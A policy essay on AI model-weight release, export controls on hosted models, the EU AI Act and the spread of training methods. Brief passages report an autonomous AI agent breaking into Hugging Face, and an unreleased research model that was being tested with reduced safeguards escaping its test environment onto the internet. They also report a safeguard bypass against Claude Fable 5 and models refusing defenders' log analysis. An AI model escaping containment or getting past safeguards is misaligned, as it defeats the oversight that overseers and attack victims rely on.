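- It can give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights.
- It can publish the weights at once with safeguards, which a skilled user can remove.
- It can publish the weights at once with minimal restrictions.

If the lab withholds the weights, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding one stays constant over time, with a yearly rate of *a* for adversaries and *d* for defenders. The chance that adversaries have a substitute within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*at*), and their average wait is 1/*a* years. In the baseline, *a* is 0.95 and *d* is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

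The first result compares how much of the value of access each group keeps when the weights are withheld. The model discounts later access at a rate *r*, set at 0.35 a year. Adversaries keep a share *a*/(*a* + *r*) of the discounted value they would get from having the weights from the start, and defenders keep *d*/(*d* + *r*). With the baseline numbers, adversaries keep 73% and defenders keep 67%. Withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when *a* is greater than *d*.

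Release adds little by a given date for a group that would probably have found a substitute by then anyway. If the model is worth *q* to adversaries, release adds *q* × e^(−*at*) to their expected capability at year *t*. The formula for defenders is the same, with *d* in place of *a*. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds 39% of the model's value for adversaries after one year and 50% for defenders. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly all of the model's value because they have few other sources.

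Releasing model weights can be a mistake even when defenders benefit more than adversaries. Commey therefore ranks the policies by welfare, the discounted sum of yearly benefits minus yearly harm, less a one-time penalty because nobody can recall open weights. Harm depends on the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, rising faster as the gap widens, and opportunistic misuse adds to it. Wider access also helps defenders, since many maintainers cover software that a few selected partners would miss. In a simplified version of the model, release becomes better than control once *a* passes a certain level, but no such level exists if misuse or the one-time penalty is severe enough.

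A head start helps only if the selected defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the lab publishes. If defenders deploy at a yearly rate *m*, adversaries find substitutes at a yearly rate *a*, and the head start lasts *w* years, the chance of this is *m*/(*m* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *a*)*w*)). With the baseline rate of 2.5 for *m*, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (*m* = 0.5) and fast adversaries (*a* = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer head start hardly improves the chance.

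Commey calculated welfare for the baseline and then found the best policy under 2,048 other combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Head start for defenders, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

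Commey chose the inputs behind these shares to illustrate the argument, so the shares are not probabilities. They also change a lot with the inputs. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases when the ranges of assumptions are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide. The baseline also assumes that open weights bring at least four times the yearly benefit of controlled access. This assumption affects the ranking at least as much as how fast adversaries find substitutes. Someone who expects an AI model to help with a pandemic weapon would enter a far larger one-time cost and get a different answer. Commey's model is more useful for showing which facts a decision depends on than for making the decision.

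### Testing the model against 2026

The gap between open and closed models is the best available evidence on waiting times. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

This lag can serve as a rough check, though Commey warns that it is not the same as an adversary's waiting time. If adversaries wait four to seven months on average, *a* is between 1.7 and 3. A one-year head start then succeeds 45–58% of the time instead of 70%. Withholding reduces the discounted value of access for adversaries by only 10–17%, compared with 27% in the baseline.

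However, defenders can download the same models. Commey treats the two groups' waits as independent, but a Chinese company's release reaches both on the same day. If such releases are the main source of substitutes, *a* and *d* are nearly equal, and withholding favours neither side. Adversaries would keep an advantage mainly through theft and access to the hardware needed to run very large models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026, but recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, which a state agency can obtain more easily than a small hospital can.

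In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs regarded this as a security risk, but it also suggests that defenders with some technical staff can find substitutes faster than assumed in the baseline.

A break-in at Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing AI models, is a more direct example. In July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had got into its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the agent's more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and running it themselves also kept the evidence inside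 the company. GLM's developer, Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but the listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading what Zhipu publishes.

The incident supports Commey's view that controlled access can fail defenders when they need it most. But it is only one case, and the defenders could download a substitute. A better model might have done the work faster, but nobody compared them.

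Open models help casual attackers as well. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at advertised prices. Withholding an American model can keep those attackers from getting anything better than what is already public for some months, which is worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities. The delay may be longer for models that a company never releases, because AISI measures the lag of open models from the date a closed model is released.

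### Guarding the file

A lab has little influence over foreign releases, but it can make theft harder. In 2024 Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND set out five security levels for model weights. Each level should protect the weights against a stronger kind of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources RAND had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
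| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The lower levels are mostly ordinary good practice, such as strong logins and prompt software updates. At level 3 a lab keeps its copies of the weights in a few places, lets staff work with them only through a restricted interface, and watches for disloyal insiders. The upper levels add specialised hardware that keeps weights encrypted while in use, strict physical security and, at the top, isolation from the internet. In 2024 RAND thought that labs could not yet reach level 5, and expected that doing so would take at least five years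 and require government help.

The large size of the weight file helps protect it at every level. If a lab limits the traffic leaving its servers to 100 kilobytes a second, copying V4's 0.8 terabytes would take about three months. Copying a compact training method under the same limit would take only a moment.

The leading labs seldom state which of RAND's security levels they meet, so outsiders have to infer it. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which it first applied in May 2025, includes limits on outgoing traffic and aims to stop criminal groups and most insiders. It does not aim to stop insiders with exceptional access or the most sophisticated attackers, including states that specifically target the company. This roughly matches RAND's level 3, with gaps. Google's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend security for models with particular abilities, not to report what Google has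 achieved. OpenAI encrypts its saved weights, which is only one of many measures the upper levels call for.

The Hugging Face break-in is a further reason for doubt. OpenAI's investigation found that one of the company's own unreleased research models was mainly responsible. The model was running with reduced safeguards in a test of hacking ability and had gained unauthorised access to the internet. Nobody stole any weights, but a test environment that a model can get out of falls short of the isolation RAND described.

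A university lab would struggle to meet even level 3. Its computing cluster may serve hundreds of people from many departments, who bring their own laptops and leave when their degrees or contracts end. The university has no staff to monitor insiders, and most professors would object if it hired some. A restricted interface would also prevent much of the research. Academics who study how models work need to read the activity inside them and alter the weights, and they want students to be able to repeat their experiments the next year on another machine.

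A few universities run separate laboratories for classified work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that could get closer to the upper security levels. These laboratories protect their work by excluding most students and foreign researchers. If the government required level 4 for frontier weights, nearly all academic research on how models work internally would depend on open-weight models, as much of it already does.

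### Publication under the EU AI Act

European law can have the opposite effect to 4E091, because publishing a model may bring it under regulation. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that researchers can lose the Act's research exemption by uploading their work with a paper, as AI conferences encourage them to do.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption covers use inside the lab or by a direct collaborator, but the article contains nothing about publication. The Act's duties generally begin when someone first makes a system or model available on the EU market, even free of charge. A separate exemption for product development ends at the same point.

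A doctoral student might build a system for grading exams, a use the Act classes as high-risk. The system is exempt while she tests it on old exam papers within her department. If she then puts a working demonstration online, she may have to meet the same risk management, documentation and security requirements as a company selling the system, for as long as it is in use. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million. The Act can apply to her even if she works in Boston, provided she offers the system in the EU.

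The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones. Developers of open general-purpose models are exempt from only some of their duties, and from none if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. By the earlier estimates, Llama 3.1 is over that threshold and V4 is just under it, not counting the later stages of training. The Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model, so the hypothetical university model would narrowly avoid being classed as one.

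The main counterargument is that the Act refers to supplying a product "in the course of a commercial activity", and a student who uploads a file isn't trading. The Commission's general guidance on product rules also excludes occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act applies to public authorities as well as companies, so "commercial" must have a wider meaning. That argument seems weak for a lone doctoral student but more plausible for a project with a corporate partner who hopes to use the result.

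Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to make universities a priority. The more likely harm is that cautious university lawyers will advise against publishing. An amendment in force since July 2026 has, though, postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027. In the meantime, researchers could publish only the weights, without an interface or a demonstration, because the high-risk duties apply to complete systems. This doesn't help with general-purpose models, because their duties apply to the model itself. The Commission acknowledged in late 2025 that the research exemptions need official guidance, though it was thinking mainly of medical AI.

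## When access to a hosted model counts as an export

Most people who use a leading closed model send questions over the internet to the developer's servers and never receive the model's weights. Until June 2026, American companies assumed that this needed no export licence, regardless of who the user was. Then the Commerce Department required a licence for two Anthropic models, and users everywhere lost access to them.

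### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their successors, they were one model with two sets of safeguards. Only a small number of vetted organisations got Mythos, the less restricted version, for defensive security work.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Under this letter, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). The letter also covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

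Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that companies and public bodies in allied countries also lost the models overnight, with no remedy under their contracts.

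On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, from the Mythos requirement. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained restricted until 30 June, when he withdrew the requirement for both models. Anthropic restored public access the next day.

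In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the detailed terms are secret and that Commerce may reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

### The security dispute

The letter followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side publicly, saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". He said the bypass made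 a cyber weapon usable. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

The government had good reason to worry about misuse. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. They also describe a British and American test, published in July 2026, of whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in a web browser component. With their safeguards off, the best closed models fully exploited about 20, while Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, fully exploited none. An adversary could not have got that ability by downloading an open model, but might have got it from a hosted model whose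 safeguards failed.

Anthropic replied that Fable's safeguards had not failed in that way. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce it. Before launch, testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a bypass that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

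Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that withdrawing models over narrow flaws would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company still trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that the filter would also block harmless coding requests more often.

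Anthropic's comparison with weaker models answers the Amazon report well, although Anthropic did the testing itself. It answers the general worry less well because it shows only what one bypass produced. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies the underlying disagreement. One approach controls a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already get. The other controls any model with a sensitive ability, on the grounds that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread and that proof may come too late.

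The government's conduct is hard to reconcile with either approach. If the ability alone justified control, developers of comparable models should have received letters too, but Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to send them. Anthropic was also fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court at the time, which made some observers suspect a political motive.

### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter relied on two authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

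The second authority is an odd basis for a worldwide ban because it concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to foreign persons of every nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual grounds for concern, but finds no precedent for applying the requirement to every foreign person.

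The first authority raised a procedural question. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice. The same section of the Act requires both before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee in July that the is-informed letter had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to. Is-informed letters in general may not need that review, but his answer doesn't explain why this one could rely on the emerging-technology power without following the process the Act requires for using it.

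Another difficulty is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. Commerce had never treated access to an AI model as an export, and BIS had repeatedly told companies that remote use of software was not one. In its opinion on rented computing power, BIS (2009) reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user and so need not ask about customers' nationality. A 2011 opinion, which Burns (2013) summarised in a talk to university research administrators, found no problem with a cloud provider's foreign IT staff either.

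BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the closest to the Anthropic case. It concerned customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS concluded that these customers receive no export of software, but added that there "may be export of technology in this context".

In the opinions, BIS answered questions about particular services, none of which could write an attack program for the customer, so it could reasonably argue that hosted AI is different. But companies had relied on its advice for 17 years, and BIS didn't explain the change in its letter.

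The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would give BIS clearer authority by adding remote access to the activities it can regulate. The bill covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate, where it was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The large majority suggests that the House thought BIS lacked this power, although some members may have wanted only to remove doubt.

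A court nearly had to decide this question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had a contractual right to use it. Legion argued that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, and that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from such bans.

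Legion dropped the case after regaining access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The firm represented Legion, so it has an interest in criticizing the government, but it is right that the settlement with Anthropic created no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The next customer's lawsuit may also go undecided, since the government can end a case by lifting the ban before a judge rules.

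### What a user obtains

An ordinary answer from a hosted model gives the user nothing that export law has traditionally controlled. Someone in Lyon who asks a model to correct a spreadsheet gets the corrected spreadsheet but learns nothing about the model's weights, source code or training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this exchange a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch".

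Some answers may contain controlled technology. Rozenshtein argues that the EAR's definition of technology could cover an answer that helps someone build a listed cyberattack tool. The 2014 opinion's remark about technology allows this reading. An answer that only repeats textbooks and public papers would normally count as published information and fall outside the EAR. A new design that the model works out would not be published, and exporting it could require a licence if it concerned a listed item.

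Confidential documents are a more immediate risk for universities. Suppose a lab uploads a sponsor's files on gate-all-around transistors and lets a newly arrived Chinese student question a model about them. If the answers reveal the controlled details, she learns as much as if she had opened the files, and the lab would probably need a licence. The lab is more likely to be responsible than the model's developer, because it chose to upload the files and let her ask about them.

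To control such answers, regulators would have to examine their content. Lutnick's letter instead named the two models and did not identify any listed item that their answers might help someone make. Until someone requests an answer, there is at most potential access to technology, and the Harvard Law Review notes that BIS does not count potential access as a release.

Users can also collect answers in bulk and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. The technique is common and often legitimate. DeepSeek, for example, used a form of it to train one V4 model to imitate DeepSeek's own specialist models. But most leading American companies forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

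In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic based its identification of the companies on its own records, which outsiders cannot check.

These numbers are small for a training run, though large for a customer. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, 16 million of them would contain 16 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the text on which DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model. That is too little to replace the first stage of training, but the answers would be much more useful in the later stages, when a model that already has broad knowledge learns to reason or write code from good examples. The imitator gains some of the original's abilities but not its weights,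 and still needs its own base model, chips and engineers. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and none of the three companies has published such a comparison.

Distillation gives Commerce its best argument that access amounts to a transfer, and it may have been one reason for the June letter. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. But the report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

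Harvard Law Review answers the legal argument by comparing access to a model with access to a program's object code. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation should not make access a release. The analogy is persuasive for foreigners in the United States but less so for users abroad, because sending them object code would be an ordinary export.

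A nationality rule would also be a poor defence against distillation. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, and the accounts it identified got around that ban. A company that can set up thousands of false accounts can probably get Americans to open some of them. Limiting unusual volumes of questions and checking for accounts that act together would target the copying directly.

### The November rule on chips

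BIS took a different approach to remote access in the rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. The rule concerns advanced chips that people use over the internet, not AI models. BIS (2026) said in a press release that it wanted to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. Computing power counts as significant at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that threshold.

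Morrison Foerster adds that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep serving those customers. The test had already appeared in a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), which called for chip exporters to list remote users by their parent company's headquarters.

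The November rule largely avoids the argument over whether remote use is an export, because it attaches the licence to the chips, and shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export. It is also easier to apply than the June letter, under which Anthropic had to sort hundreds of millions of users in an evening. A data centre has few customers that need hundreds of advanced chips, and each signs a contract and can produce company records.

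The headquarters test covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company but not a Chinese citizen who works at MIT. It would miss a Chinese intelligence officer employed by a German firm. A nationality rule might stop that officer, but it would also have to stop the firm's other foreign staff, including the Germans. The headquarters test is also weak against front companies, because the exporter needs a licence only if it knows who the customer is or ignores clear signs.

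A government could apply the same test to hosted models. Anthropic has voluntarily done something similar since September 2025, when it stopped serving companies majority-owned from China or other countries where it does not offer its products. This works for business accounts but is of little use for individuals, because it depends on a company's ownership or headquarters.

### A nationality rule in a university lab

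Suppose the government made the June requirement permanent for the most capable hosted models. An American professor with four foreign doctoral students would need to know each student's immigration status, because the rule would not cover permanent residents or refugees, and the model's developer would want proof of that status. The students it did cover could not start work until the developer had obtained licences for them. At the average licensing speed in 2025, that would take about two months, more than three times as long as the June ban lasted.

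Cutting off the students' access to the model would take more than cancelling their logins, because researchers often share one account and call a model from inside coding tools or automated scripts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that such indirect use could also count as a deemed export. If an American student wrote a script that sent the whole lab's questions to the model, the professor would have to work out who had asked each one.

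The fundamental research exclusion would protect the lab's publishable results but not its access to the model, which is an input that belongs to someone else. The exemptions of 26 June would not have helped much either, because they went to organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. They also covered foreign employees, and many doctoral students are not employees.

Most labs would probably give up the model rather than restrict access by members' nationality. They could use an older American model or download an open-weight one, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The rule would then move American academics onto Chinese models without stopping a state agency that can open accounts through intermediaries.

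A rule like this would also hurt the developer's own security work. Rozenshtein points out that keeping foreign employees away from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security that set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its release. Developers can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, for example to repair their software before attackers can use the model. The order gave national security and cybersecurity officials 60 days to develop a classified method for deciding which models the order covers. Spencer Fane notes that the order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental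 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Companies began following this route while the Anthropic ban was still in force. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, after telling officials who the partners were. The company called this a short-term step. Anthropic later promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests.

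It is doubtful that the process is fully voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS can restrict the spread of a model whose developer stays outside the process, and that the industry now knows this. VandeHei's report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models adds to the doubt.

Testing a model before release is still a better way to control it than the June letter. Officials can raise a problem before hospitals and software companies depend on the model, and a fix to its safeguards protects against American criminals as well as foreign ones. But the government keeps its method for choosing models secret, and Hoefer observed in June that no published standard specified which test results would lead to which restrictions. A developer that completes the 30 days could therefore still receive a letter like Anthropic's the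 following week.

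## Training recipes and the people who carry them

In June, the Commerce Department was able to restrict Anthropic's models by naming them in a letter. It could not easily have restricted the methods for training them this way, because few people outside the company know what those methods are. American export law does not restrict most knowledge of this kind, while China has begun to limit where people who have it may travel.

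### From a published formula to a list of failures

Part of any recipe is usually public. In 2024 DeepSeek published a method of reinforcement learning that it later used for its R1 reasoning model. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program marks each attempt, and training pushes the model towards the attempts that beat the group's average. The size of the push for one attempt is:

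(its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are right, with a right answer scoring 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a push of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An engineer could explain this to a friend in a few minutes.

The formula doesn't help researchers choose the problems, stop the model from fooling the program that grades its answers, or keep a very large model stable through weeks of training. Labs work these things out by experiment, and many experiments fail. DeepSeek's R1 report described two failed approaches, including rewarding individual steps of reasoning. Most failures go unpublished, but a researcher who changes jobs can save new colleagues months by telling them what not to try.

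Learning which ideas still work in a large model is especially expensive. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that, according to industry practitioners, many ideas succeed in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Nobody can memorize that data, though people can remember the methods for selecting it.

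The later stages of a training recipe can make a model much more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A company that already has a good base model, as several Chinese companies do, could therefore gain a lot from the reinforcement-learning part of the recipe alone.

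### What a two-year lead would save

Better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, but estimates of how quickly they do so vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3× a year from the falling prices of open models. Epoch AI converts the results of training experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) to 2.2× a year for models trained with about 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's own best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, is at the high end.

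Suppose a developer using two-year-old methods needs 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Training would take 289 days. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, stealing the newest methods would divide the training time by *g*².

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Saving from a two-year lead | Training time |
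|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods | – | – | 289 days |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2× | 5× | 58 days |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 9× | 32 days |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 100× | 3 days |
| MIRI | 60× | 3,600× | 2 hours |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast for a frontier model. MIRI measures how quickly the computing power needed to reach a known level of ability falls, and its measure probably includes some models that learned from other models' answers. But even the low end of Epoch AI's range implies that the thief would save three quarters of the computing power.

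Two years is also longer than the lead any American lab is likely to have. DeepSeek estimates that it is three to six months behind. Methods from six months ahead would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 if methods improve 3× a year, or 3.2 if they improve 10×. That would help a developer short of chips, but the saving is far smaller than it would be with a two-year lead.

The saving also depends on how much computing power the recipient has. Epoch AI notes that a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older type of network in an experiment at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that for very small models, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. A stolen method may therefore be worth much more to a state laboratory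 with thousands of chips than to a criminal group with a few. However, the study extrapolates a very long way from small experiments.

OpenAI may have run something like this experiment on itself. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of the company's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes this to OpenAI failing to scale up the first stage of training for two years, then applying two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the faster decline shows how much accumulated methods can help a company with plenty of chips. But the loss figures combine the effects of methods, data and computing power, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate them.

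### How quickly methods spread

OpenAI showed the first of its o1 reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing the training method. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, with its weights and a detailed report. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months while using less computing power for training. Imitating OpenAI's models may explain some of that speed. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

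DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or code, and within days Hugging Face had started a public project to rebuild them. Methods also travel from America to China and back. In late 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators posted Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of data). The following February, the Chinese company Moonshot published a free account of how to make Muon work for large language models, and reported that it needed about half the computing power of the standard optimiser.

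A lab can know an idea without being able to exploit it, though. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum thread that began in 2024, compares the pace of improvement at two labs. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's made a similar jump only in late 2025, many months after the R1 report was published. The data are sparse, and others credit the later jump to AI coding assistants. If the thread is right, a rich and expert American lab still needed a year or more to get the full benefit of an idea whose outline was public.

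### Trade secrets, contracts and closed projects

Trade secret law is the main legal protection for an unpublished recipe. It forbids taking the recipe by theft or by breaking a promise of confidentiality, but it does not stop a rival from discovering the same method independently or working it out from a product.

xAI's failed suit against OpenAI illustrates how hard it is to protect a method that someone may have passed on in speech. By the end, the claim had narrowed to one event, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. xAI alleged that Xuechen Li had disclosed its reinforcement-learning and other late-stage training techniques for Grok 4 in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. It tried to show that OpenAI must have known these were secrets, partly by alleging that Li had displayed or read aloud a slide marked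 "confidential". The judge found this inadequate. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than a million dollars of its legal fees.

A company that suspects theft must also show that its rival used the secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that this is difficult because a frontier model's source code runs to millions of lines, and even if a stolen piece turned up in a rival's files, its effect on the finished model would be very hard to trace. The plaintiff usually can't inspect those files until the case has survived its early stages, and xAI's case did not survive them.

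Contracts fill some of the gap. Lab employees normally sign confidentiality agreements, but California, where most American labs are, does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI Motion to Dismiss Granted* notes that the state also rejects the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which some courts elsewhere use to stop people from taking a job where they could hardly avoid using their old employer's secrets. British law is more favorable to employers. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind kept some staff in Britain from working for rivals for up to a year after they left.

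Labs can also limit what each employee learns. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened access to its most sensitive algorithms, and that staff working on o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. These limits reduce what one departing engineer, or a thief like Linwei Ding, can take. But they also lead teams to repeat one another's failures, which slows the company down. And the people at the centre of a project, whom rivals most want to hire, still know nearly everything about it.

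Export control adds little, since sharing general training know-how seldom needs a licence. An American citizen who moves abroad to work takes it along.

### China's limits on travel

China has restricted foreign travel by people who have this knowledge. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that government agencies had begun requiring leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The limits widened in September. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, summarises a later Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for a short trip. The policy is not a total ban, and it is unclear whether every restricted person's family faces the same rule.

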